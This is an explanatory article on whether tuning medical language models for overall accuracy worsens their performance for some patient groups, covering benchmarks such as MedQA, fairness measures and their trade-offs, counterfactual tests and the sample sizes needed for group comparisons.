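# Whether optimising medical language models for overall accuracy worsens their performance for some patient groups

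## Medical language models, benchmark scores and patient groups

A medical language model is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write) that people use for medical work. Some, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are general-purpose, while others, such as Google's MedGemma, have had extra training on medical material. Developers usually judge both kinds by aggregate accuracy, the share of all test cases a model gets right, regardless of which patients the cases concern. Aggregate accuracy can rise while the model serves some patient groups (patients who share a recorded attribute such as race, sex, age band, income or language) worse than others. Few researchers have directly tested whether tuning for accuracy has this effect.

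### What the models do and what MedQA scores

Medical language models can be used for many kinds of task. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 121, drawn up with the help of 29 clinicians, and sorts them into decision support, note writing, communication with patients, research assistance and administration. A model may answer an exam question, judge how urgently someone needs care (triage), find a diagnosis in a discharge summary or, if it accepts images, describe an X-ray. It may also predict risk. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could predict from hospital records whether an inpatient would go home within 24 hours, or whether an emergency patient would need intensive care within 24 hours.

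Evaluations of language models in healthcare cover a much narrower range of tasks than clinical work does. According to figures that Bedi and colleagues cite, about 64% of them cover only licensing exams and diagnosis, and 5% use real patient records.

The best-known exam benchmark is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* and assembled from professional medical board exams in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Most describe one patient in a paragraph and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in care, with four answers to choose from. Developers may train on 10,178 of the questions and try out ideas on another 1,272, the development set. The score is the share of the remaining 1,273 test questions answered correctly.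 The best method Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the English test questions right.

### Where developers optimise the score

Developers can try to raise a model's benchmark score in several ways, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples from the target task, here medical questions with their answers, so that the right answer becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning does not require worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at a question, a program checks each against the answer key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the program scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question. The "group" in the name is a set of answers, not of patients. *EQPO* (2025) proposes a change to GRPO, arguing that patient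 groups with many training examples supply more of the updates.

Prompt selection does not change the model. The developer tries several instructions or sets of examples on the development questions and keeps whichever scores best. A hospital can also choose between models without training one. *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports MedQA scores for 22 models. Among the small ones, the specialised medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 70.78% and the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 74.23%, so a hospital choosing between them on this score alone would pick Qwen3-8B. A developer can take all of these steps in turn, keeping the higher-scoring version each time, without looking at who the patients were.

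### Medprompt

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, November 2023) shows how much prompting alone can raise a benchmark score. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with a simple prompt containing five examples, and 90.2% with a new prompting method, Medprompt, which left the model itself unchanged. The previous best score was 86.5%, from Google's Med-PaLM 2. Google had fine-tuned that model partly on the benchmark datasets, tried several prompting methods and reported the best result for each dataset.

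Medprompt combines three techniques. For each test question, it puts the five most similar training questions in the prompt as examples. Each example includes a chain of reasoning that GPT-4 wrote beforehand, and the researchers discarded every example whose reasoning led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a new order each time, and Medprompt uses the most frequent answer. The written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the matched examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each, though these gains depend on the order in which the techniques are added. Using twenty examples and eleven votes raised the score slightly, to 90.6%.

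Nori and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset until the end to check that they had not merely fitted the prompt to questions they had already seen. GPT-4 did slightly better on the held-back part (91.3% on average, against 90.6% on the rest). But they reported only overall scores. In their section on risks, they wrote that they "do not yet understand how optimization in pursuit of top-level performance" might affect equitable performance across subpopulations.

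Three years later, the best models score close to the maximum on MedQA. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, recorded a best score of 96.86%, from GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen other models, and ten of them beat the human expert baseline of 87%. The top four scored too close together for MedQA to distinguish them, so it is a poor guide for choosing among the best models. Other medical tests leave more room for improvement. The best model scored 83.8% on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, against 90% for experts. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices on three exam benchmarks, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Developers still publish MedQA scores; the *KMed-31B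 Technical Report* (2026) lists MedQA among six medical benchmarks.

### Why one number conceals groups

If nine in ten patients belong to a majority group, a new version of a model can gain one point of accuracy for that group and lose nine points for the remaining tenth without changing its overall accuracy. Detecting the loss requires disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group.

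It is hard to compare a model's accuracy across patient groups using MedQA. Its questions about men and women concern different diseases, so one cannot simply compare the scores on each set. *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of bias in medical question answering, reviewed all 1,273 test questions and excluded those with no patient, those that needed an image, and those in which sex or race might bear on the diagnosis. It removed every mention of race, gender and socioeconomic status from the rest, so that it could add chosen descriptions and compare the answers. The exam's rules also exclude a source of error that remains in the clinic. *MedFuzz* (2024) explains that the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-writes the licensing exam, forbids questions that use a patient's characteristics to tempt the candidate into a stereotype.

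A counterfactual test gives a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's described identity. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. They put one of six combinations of race and sex in front of each question and compared the model's answer with its answer to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). An accuracy score on the original questions does not measure these changes.

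The figure should be discounted somewhat. A program added the descriptions mechanically, so one question described the same patient as both "a 45-year-old white male" and a 25-year-old woman. The models also ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so some answers would probably have changed anyway. Even so, MedGemma 27B was the most accurate of the six models and changed its answers least, while OpenBioLLM 8B was the least accurate and changed them most. This is some evidence against the idea that greater accuracy must make answers less stable. But the comparison is between different systems, so it does not show how tuning affects any one of them.

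Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, looked for hidden differences by topic by scoring three models on 48 public health topics. Answers on chronic conditions were 13.8% worse. They take this as a warning for older and minority patients, who have more chronic disease, but they inferred the patient groups from the topics and did not measure patients directly.

### Which groups the data record

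Real patient records are a better source, if they include patients' demographics. They usually list age and sex, but race and ethnicity are less complete. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to census data. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3% of the records, and in another 8.0% the entry disagreed with the census. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients and highest for American Indian and Alaska Native, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients, whose groups are already the hardest to measure because they are small. Correcting for missing and mismatched entries changed the calculated rate of type 2 diabetes among Pacific Islanders by 24 percent.

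Medical records seldom include income, so researchers use substitutes. Brown and colleagues used insurance type and a deprivation index for the patient's neighbourhood. Records often include the patient's preferred language, but it is not always correct. In *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, researchers interviewed 323 patients in three Toronto hospitals and found that the record had the right language for 86% of them, but for only 69% of those who preferred a language other than English.

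Fairness research concentrates on the patient characteristics that datasets label. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, reviewed 467 studies. Race or ethnicity appeared in 55.9% of them, sex or gender in 51.6% and age in 30.2%, while language and education appeared far less often. Developers disclose such characteristics even less often. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* cites a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers reported the age distribution of study patients for fewer than 20% of the devices, race or ethnicity for 3.6% and any socioeconomic information for 1%. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, reviewers found no ethnic breakdown of the training data for 44% of the US clinical models they examined.

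Researchers are sometimes not allowed to use patient-group labels that exist. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* reports no model scores by patient group because the data controllers, worried that patients could be identified, did not let anyone link patient identifiers to the documents.

### Three meanings of "degrades equitable performance"

Even with perfect labels there is room for confusion, since people use the phrase for at least three different things:

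- (a) The gap widens, a gap being the difference in a stated performance measure between two groups.
- (b) A group's own performance falls.
- (c) A group does worse than it would under another available system.

Suppose a hospital tests three systems on 1,000 patients, 800 in group A and 200 in group B.

| System | Group A correct | Group B correct | Gap | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 79.2% |
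| Same model, tuned for accuracy | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 88.0% |
| Alternative system | 88% | 84% | 4 points | 87.2% |

Tuning has widened the gap from four points to ten, but group B does better than before, so this is a case of (a) without (b). Someone who objects only when a group's accuracy falls would not object to this. But a hospital that buys the system with the highest aggregate accuracy will buy the tuned model, and group B will then get 80% accuracy when it could have had 84%. This is (c), which seems the most practical complaint of the three for a patient in group B.

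A small gap between patient groups can be a floor effect, meaning that the gap is small only because the system performs badly for everyone. In the hospital predictions that Brown and colleagues studied, GPT-4 had smaller gaps by race, sex and age than a conventional model trained on the hospital's own data, but its predictions were poor. On a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.629 for discharge and 0.602 for intensive care, while the conventional model scored 0.847 and 0.894. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the same pattern can occur with any weak system.

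### The decisive test

To find out whether optimising for accuracy harms a group, researchers would score a single model on patients whose groups are recorded. They would then make one change meant to raise accuracy, such as fine-tuning or a new prompt, and score the result on the same patients. They would report the results for every group both times. This would answer (a) and (b) for that model and those patients. To answer (c), they would also score a rival system on the same patients.

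Medprompt came close. Nori and colleagues had the same GPT-4 and the same questions before and after. They lacked only the groups.

Such a test is only useful if the groups are large enough. With 200 patients, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so group B's four-point gain in the table could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions patient by patient narrows the margin, as does running each version several times. Fine-tuning also introduces new data along with the accuracy objective, so if the model then does worse for a group, either could be the cause. To separate the two, experimenters should train another version on the same data with a different objective.

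Most of the available evidence is weaker than this. Comparing two finished systems, such as MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, mixes the effect of accuracy with the effects of size, training data and design. A theoretical argument can establish that a higher average may leave some patients worse served, but finding out how often that happens requires measurement.

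## How differences between patient groups are measured

A test that compares a model before and after tuning has to report results for every patient group, and its conclusion depends heavily on which measure it uses. A model can be equally accurate for two groups while it misses sick patients in one and raises false alarms in the other. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have defined many measures that separate these errors, most of them before anyone used large language models in medicine. These measures often give conflicting results.

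### The measures, worked on one table

Two measures need nothing but right and wrong answers:

- accuracy gap = highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy
- worst-group accuracy = lowest group accuracy

Apart from comparing accuracy, most standard ways of measuring differences between patient groups require a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. They don't work on a multiple-choice exam such as MedQA, because "option C" is neither a positive nor a negative finding.

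Suppose a language model processes the notes of 2,000 patients and flags suspected cases of heart failure. The disease is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heart failure, flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 60 |
| Heart failure, missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 40 |
| No heart failure, flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 30 |
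| No heart failure, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 870 |

Five rates follow from these counts, and each standard measure compares one or two of them between the groups.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Measure that compares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 88.0% | 93.0% | Accuracy gap: 5 points |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 24.0% | 9.0% | Demographic parity difference: 15 points |
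| True positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80.0% | 60.0% | Equal opportunity difference: 20 points |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10.0% | 3.3% | Equalised odds, together with the TPR |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 66.7% | 66.7% | Predictive parity: satisfied |

Whether the model appears to serve group A or group B better depends on the measure used. Its accuracy is five percentage points higher in group B, but it misses 40% of heart failure cases in that group, compared with 20% in group A. The share of flags that are correct is the same in both groups, at two in three.

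Group B has the higher accuracy because heart failure is rarer there. A model that never flagged anyone would be right for 90% of Group B's patients. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the extreme example of a program that always answers "no cancer", which is more than 99% accurate for a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. Accuracy also counts missed cases and false alarms equally, although a missed case usually harms the patient more.

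Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed equal opportunity and the stricter equalised odds, which requires both the TPR and the FPR to match. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on detecting glaucoma, reduces equalised odds to a single number, the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, which is 20 points here. Hardt et al. argued against demographic parity, which requires only that the model flag the same share of each group. A perfect model would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and so would fail demographic parity by ten points. A bad model could pass by flagging the right patients in one group and the wrong patients in the other, as long as it flagged the same share of each group. Demographic parity is more useful when both groups need the same care by construction, as in a counterfactual test. Any difference in the care the model recommends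 to the two groups is then an allocation disparity.

Calibration by group applies to models that give a probability. Among patients to whom the model assigns a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to have the disease, and this should hold in each group separately:

- share with the disease among patients given score *s* = *s*, in every group

A yes-or-no flag is a very crude score, but the invented model nearly meets a looser standard of calibration, under which patients with the same flag result must be equally likely to have heart failure in both groups. Two thirds of flagged patients have heart failure in each group. Among unflagged patients, 5.3% have it in group A and 4.4% in group B. A model can therefore be almost calibrated in this sense and still miss twice as large a share of one group's cases.

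Some medical papers combine accuracy and the gap in one number:

- equity-scaled accuracy = overall accuracy / (1 + spread between groups)

Papers differ in how they measure the spread. *FairEnc* adds up the distances between each group's score and the overall score, whereas *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of medical imaging models, uses the standard deviation of the group scores. Both apply the formula to scores other than accuracy. In the example, overall accuracy is 90.5% and each group is 2.5 points away from it. Adding the two distances gives 0.905 / 1.05, or 86.2%. Using the standard deviation, also 2.5 points, gives 0.905 / 1.025, or 88.3%. The figures in *EQPO* fit the standard-deviation version. One model with an accuracy of 76.62% and a standard deviation of 4.76 points has an equity-scaled accuracy of 73.15%. *FairSeg* (2023), a dataset for outlining structures in medical images,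 warns that this version may differ only slightly from the overall score. Readers therefore cannot compare equity-scaled scores from two papers without checking the formula. Neither version takes into account which group scores higher or which kind of error each group suffers.

### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

The disagreement in the table would remain with almost any other numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why while studying COMPAS, a score used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right. In the data,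 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and the error rates of any yes-or-no prediction obey this equation, where *p* is the prevalence (the share of the group who reoffend, or who have the disease):

- FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If a model has the same positive predictive value in two groups with different prevalence, its true positive rate and false positive rate cannot both be the same across those groups. The only useful exception is a model that produces no false positives.

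Suppose the developer of the heart failure model raises group B's TPR to 80%, to match group A's, and keeps the PPV at two thirds. The equation then gives group B an FPR of 4.4%, still less than half of group A's 10%. If the developer instead matches both TPR and FPR to group A's, the model will flag 80 patients in group B correctly and 90 wrongly. Its PPV for group B falls to 47%, so a doctor would have reason to trust the same flag less for a patient in group B.

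Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probability scores. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Patients who have the disease get the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence. It can nearly meet them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it covers doctors' estimates as well as a language model's.

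Both are theoretical results about the measures, and neither shows that tuning for accuracy harms anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem gives some support to optimising for accuracy, since a nearly perfect model would nearly satisfy all three conditions. But most diseases are more common in some groups than in others, certainly in some age groups. An imperfect model for such a disease will fail at least one fairness measure, so critics can always find one to cite. Researchers therefore need to choose the measure before they see the results, based on which error matters most. For a screening tool, that is usually a missed case, so equal opportunity is usually the suitable measure.

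### Gaps that are small for the wrong reason

When a model performs badly for every patient group, the gap between groups is small because all the scores are near the minimum, which is called a floor effect. The gap can widen as the model improves, so in a before-and-after test a real improvement can look like a new unfairness.

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) may have recorded a gap between patient groups widening as overall accuracy rose. Stinard tested language models on 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, first without access to the records and then with a system that retrieved the relevant facts. Without the records, accuracy was 22.4% for White patients and 20.0% for non-White patients. With retrieval, it was 71.7% and 61.8%. The gap grew from 2.4 to 9.9 points, even though accuracy for non-White patients tripled. Before-and-after experiments that report results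 by group are rare. But only ten of the patients were non-White, and Stinard calls the group comparison "severely underpowered". Stinard, who is a physician, also audited some of the reference answers and found 56% of them defective.

Near the top of the scale, the distortion is in the opposite direction. If accuracy rises from 80% and 76% in two groups to 98% and 96%, the gap halves from four points to two. But the ratio of the worse-served group's error rate to the other group's rises from 1.2 to 2. Both descriptions are correct, so papers should report each group's score as well as the gap.

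A gap can also close through levelling down, which makes the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more of the cancers in Black patients than in White patients. Suppose it finds 70% of the cancers in Black patients and 85% in White patients. The hospital could raise the 70% to perhaps 78% by having the system flag more of the Black patients it is unsure about, though this would cause some false alarms. If any further increase would cause too many, the hospital could still close the remaining seven-point gap by relabelling uncertain White patients as low risk until the system found only 78% of their cancers too. Seven more of every 100 White patients with lung cancer would then go without follow-up, and no Black patient would benefit.

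Developers can do this without meaning to. They often look for the most accurate model among those that treat the groups equally, and the way to equalise two groups with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain predictions in both. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead, such as finding at least 80% of cancers in each.

Reporting worst-group performance alongside the gap reveals levelling down, because the gap shrinks while the worst score stays the same. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness in medical imaging, uses both measures in this way. Equity-scaled accuracy is less reliable. If two groups of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 80%, and the first drops to 80%, half the patients are worse off and nobody is better off. Yet the equity-scaled score rises from 77.3% to 80% if the formula adds up the groups' distances from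 overall accuracy. If the formula uses the standard deviation instead, the score falls from 81.0% to 80%.

### Scoring real patients

Disaggregated evaluation on real patients comes closest to measuring how well a model would work for each group. Its results reflect everything that differs between the groups, including how ill they are, how their disease presents and how much their doctors wrote down. The results therefore cannot show why a gap exists. Hardt and his co-authors proved a general version of this limit. Two situations with different causes can produce identical tables of predictions, outcomes and groups, so no measure based only on such a table can distinguish them.

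Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal scores across groups are often the wrong thing to expect. Even the best possible model, fitted to unlimited and representative data, will score worse for a group that has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. Optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of the situations they analysed. If a model already does as well as it can for every group, the only way to equalise the scores is to make it perform worse for the groups with higher scores.

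Some researchers recommend adding a controlled comparison, which reweights the whole patient population to match a group's mix of cases and then compares the group's score with the reweighted score. Suppose a model gets 90% of simple cases and 70% of complex cases right, regardless of the patient's group. If 80% of group A's cases are simple and 40% of group B's are, the model will score 86% for group A and 78% for group B. The model also scores 78% on the whole population when it is reweighted to group B's mix, so case mix accounts for the whole gap between the groups.

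Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, using it to predict people's income and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

The controlled comparison shows which cases produce a gap, but not whether a better model could have handled them, and this matters for tuned models. In the example, the model might do badly on complex cases because its training data contained few of them, and better training might have helped group B most. The reweighted score would be the same, and the gap would seem to come from the mix of cases rather than a fault in the model.

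When a patient's presence in the dataset depends on both group and outcome, even the best model for that dataset may give wrong probabilities for the population outside it. For example, uninsured patients might reach hospital only when they are very ill, while insured patients also come with mild disease. The hospital's records alone would not reveal the resulting error. The diagnoses used to score a model may also be wrong for one group. If doctors have tended to overlook a disease in women, a model that overlooks it in the same women will be scored as correct.

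### Changing only the patient's identity

A counterfactual test changes the words that describe the patient and keeps the rest of the case the same, so a systematic change in the output must come from those words. The test does not require an answer key, so researchers can use it on advice that has no single right answer, such as how soon to offer a scan. As a baseline, they need to measure how often the output changes between runs of the same unedited case.

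A counterfactual test, which changes only the identity label in a written case, misses any disadvantage that does not depend on that label. A model may have little information about how a rash looks on dark skin, and replacing "White" with "Black" will not reveal that. Nor will it reveal disadvantages caused by shorter patient notes or by patients describing their symptoms in a second language. A model also passes if it gives the same wrong answer for everyone. A model can therefore show no change in a counterfactual test and still be ten percentage points less accurate for real patients in one group.

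The correct medical answer sometimes depends on the patient's identity. A 25-year-old woman with sudden lower abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test, but a man with the same pain does not. Chest pain has different likely causes at 20 and at 70, and sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry. A model that ignored these differences would appear perfectly fair in a counterfactual test but give bad advice. Researchers can leave out cases in which identity affects the correct answer, as *FairMedQA* did, or ask clinicians to judge each change. Leaving these cases out makes the results easier to interpret, but it also removes the situations in which a model must distinguish sound medical use of a patient's identity from stereotyping.

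### Open-ended answers and written reasoning

Many questions that people put to a medical language model call for a few paragraphs in reply, which no program can simply mark right or wrong. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had people rate such answers. Their collection, EquityMedQA, contains 4,619 examples in seven datasets, written to provoke biased replies. Raters looked for six kinds of bias:

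- inaccuracy for some groups
- omission of some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- silence about the social causes of unequal health
- failure to challenge a biased premise in the question
- the potential to withhold care or information from some groups

An answer about joint pain would count as inaccurate, for example, if it said that young people are not at risk.

The raters judged single answers, compared two answers to the same question, or compared the answers to two questions that differed only in the patient's identity or context. They gave 17,099 ratings in total, mostly of Google's Med-PaLM 2. Experts in health equity found bias in 12.6% of its answers to the EquityMedQA questions, against 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. The EquityMedQA questions were designed to elicit biased answers, so 12.6% is not an estimate of how often patients would get one.

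The result also depends on who rates the answers. On one mixed set of questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and the equity experts in 22.0%, though the two groups nearly agreed on the EquityMedQA questions. Both groups also compared Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor, Med-PaLM, on ordinary health questions. They usually saw no difference, but when they did, they tended to favour the newer model: the equity experts rated its answer less biased in 19.3% of comparisons and more biased in 2.0%. Med-PaLM 2 is also more accurate on medical exams, so in this case the more accurate model was also rated less biased. However, the raters compared two finished systems rather than one system before and after tuning.

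Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, looked for bias in a model's reasoning, because reasoning may shift with the patient's identity even when the diagnosis stays the same. They made three versions of each of 2,000 medical questions, using "he", "she" or "they". They also removed one important symptom or condition at a time, which produced about 23,000 cases for each set of pronouns. GPT-4.1 explained its diagnosis for each case, and a program compared the explanations in pairs by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity score of 1 means the meanings match.

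Average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86 for the three pairs of versions, although the paper's text gives an overall figure of 0.82. These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison between two runs on an identical case, which might also score about 0.85. The researchers then read some of the least similar pairs and found changes in which symptom the model stressed, the order of its steps, the tests or treatment it discussed, and its tone.

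Some of those changes may be medically appropriate. The conditions that tended to accompany a shift in emphasis included hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth in women) and a history of breast cancer, and a doctor would reason differently about either one in a man. Ghosh and colleagues also used other language models to rewrite the questions, and the rewriting may have changed more than the pronouns.

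### How many patients a comparison needs

Every group score from a sample of patients contains sampling error. The standard error, which measures its typical size, is

- standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of patients)

Suppose a test set of 500 patients contains one group of 50 and another of 450, and a model is 80% accurate for both. The standard error of the measured accuracy is 5.7 percentage points for the smaller group and 1.9 for the larger. The standard error of the gap between the groups is then about 6 points, so the gap has to reach nearly 12 points before researchers can distinguish it from chance by the usual 95% standard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 75%, they would need about 1,100 patients in each group. Detecting an equal opportunity difference of the same size requires more patients, because only those with the disease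 count towards it. If one patient in ten has the disease, researchers would need about 11,000 patients per group to get 1,100 cases.

Sampling error can create gaps as well as hide them. If a model had a true accuracy of 80% in each of six groups of 50 patients, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about 14 percentage points on average. A paper that reports only the largest gap among many small groups will therefore nearly always report a large one, even if the model is equally accurate for all of them.

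Published studies often fall far short of these numbers. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, fine-tuned Llama models to find 13 symptoms in clinical notes. Fine-tuning raised the largest model's score from 0.75 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also compared results by race and sex, but one of their two test sets, made up of surgical patients, included only two Black patients and one Asian patient, whose results alone made up the "Asian" score.

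Counting notes rather than patients makes such groups look larger than they are, because each patient contributed 10 to 15 notes. Notes about the same person tend to resemble one another, but Thakkar and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the notes were independent. They acknowledge that the true margins may be wider and describe the group comparisons as exploratory.

Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, drew a bolder conclusion from a small sample. P-WIN, which is not a language model, uses 550 items from the health record to predict whether a patient in paediatric intensive care will soon deteriorate critically, for instance by suffering a cardiac arrest. The researchers ran it for 90 days at a Philadelphia hospital without showing its alerts to staff. It missed 17% of critical events among White patients (a sensitivity of 0.83) and 43% among Black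 patients (0.57). The P value was .07, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about seven times in 100 if P-WIN were equally sensitive for both groups. Because .07 is above the customary limit of .05, they reported that P-WIN "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

The test does not support that conclusion, because a P value above .05 means only that the data do not rule out equal sensitivity. These data are also compatible with a very large difference. The 95% interval for sensitivity in Black patients ran from 0.33 to 0.81, and a rough calculation from the two groups' intervals puts the gap between zero and about 52 percentage points. The study had 99 critical events in 62 patients, of whom 29 were White and 15 Black. Tweedy and colleagues list their fairness tests' low statistical power as a limitation. The hospital's existing warning tool detected 39% of events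 overall, so Black patients may still be better off with P-WIN even if the gap is real.

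## Why a higher average can leave some patients worse served, and when it does not

Aggregate accuracy is an average of the groups' own accuracies in which each group counts in proportion to its size. With two groups, where *w* is the smaller group's share of the test cases, the formula is

- aggregate accuracy = (1 − *w*) × accuracy in the larger group + *w* × accuracy in the smaller group

Suppose that 90% of patients belong to the larger group and that a developer compares three systems.

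| System | Larger group (90%) | Smaller group (10%) | Gap | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 79.0% |
| B | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 82.0% |
| C | 83% | 75% | 8 points | 82.2% |

Moving from A to B raises overall accuracy by three points, although the smaller group loses six. Moving from A to C raises it slightly more and helps both groups. A developer choosing among all three by overall accuracy would pick C, but its lead over B is only 0.2 points, or two or three questions on a test the size of MedQA. B could easily have scored higher by chance.

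If the smaller group makes up 10% of patients, replacing one system with another changes overall accuracy by 0.9 times the larger group's change plus 0.1 times the smaller group's. A one-point gain in the larger group therefore outweighs any loss of less than nine points in the smaller one. For a smaller group with share *w*, the ratio is (1 − *w*) / *w*, so the smaller the group, the more accuracy it can lose before overall accuracy falls. In the intensive care records that Chen, Johansson and Sontag studied in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), 2.2% of patients were Asian. A one-point gain for everyone else would outweigh a loss of up to 44 points for them.

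Fine-tuning works the same way, except that it lowers a loss instead of raising accuracy. The loss on a question is larger when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, and training reduces the average loss over all examples. A group with nine times as many examples therefore has roughly nine times as much influence on each change to the model. *EQPO* applies similar reasoning to GRPO.

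Unequal influence does no harm if the same changes help both groups, as learning what a drug does probably would. It can also be harmless when the groups require different knowledge, because a model with enough data and flexibility could reach the lowest possible loss for each group, which would also minimise the average loss. Harm requires a further cause, such as too few examples, wrong labels or a model too simple to fit everyone.

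### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and her co-authors split the error rate of each group into three parts:

- noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available
- bias, the extra error that arises because the typical model of the chosen type differs from that best predictor
- variance, the extra error that arises because a model trained on one particular sample differs from the typical model

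"Bias" is a statistical term here and does not mean prejudice. The gap between groups A and B is then

- gap = | (noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B) |

Suppose group A's error of 10% consists of 6 points of noise, 2 of bias and 2 of variance, and group B's error of 20% consists of 9, 5 and 6. More training data could remove up to four points of the ten-point gap, and a more flexible model could remove up to another three. The last three would remain until someone collected new information about the patients, such as an extra test result.

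This split is easier to define than to measure. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples, but they can rarely separate noise from bias when the input is as complicated as a clinical note. The split is still useful for predicting the effects of optimising for accuracy, because tuning affects each part differently.

A model's predictions for a group with little training data have high variance. Chen and colleagues found that error tends to fall quickly with the first examples and then level off towards a minimum. Suppose, for example, that each group's error is 10% plus 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples from that group. If one group has 900 examples and the other has 100, their errors are 13.3% and 20.0%, a gap of 6.7 points. Ten times as much data for both groups lowers the errors to 11.1% and 13.2% and the gap to 2.1 points.

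More data should therefore narrow this kind of gap, and one experiment supports that. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set of an income-prediction model from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. The experiment compared results before and after a change in the amount of data, not in the objective. Fitting a small dataset more closely is likely to widen the gap, because the model begins to memorise chance patterns in the sample, which matter most where there are few examples.

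A developer who cares only about the average will also choose different data to collect. In the invented example, adding 900 examples from the smaller group alone would almost close the original gap between the groups (error rates of 13.3% and 13.2%). Adding 900 in the existing 90/10 proportion would leave a gap of nearly five percentage points, but this developer would prefer it because the overall error would be 12.9% instead of 13.3%.

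Small groups can also benefit from the data of larger ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, error rose for both groups because each model had less data to learn from. The largest group also does not always have the lowest error. Chen and colleagues trained a simple model on word frequencies in the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%. The error rate for Black patients was much higher than for Hispanic patients, although nearly the same share of each group died.

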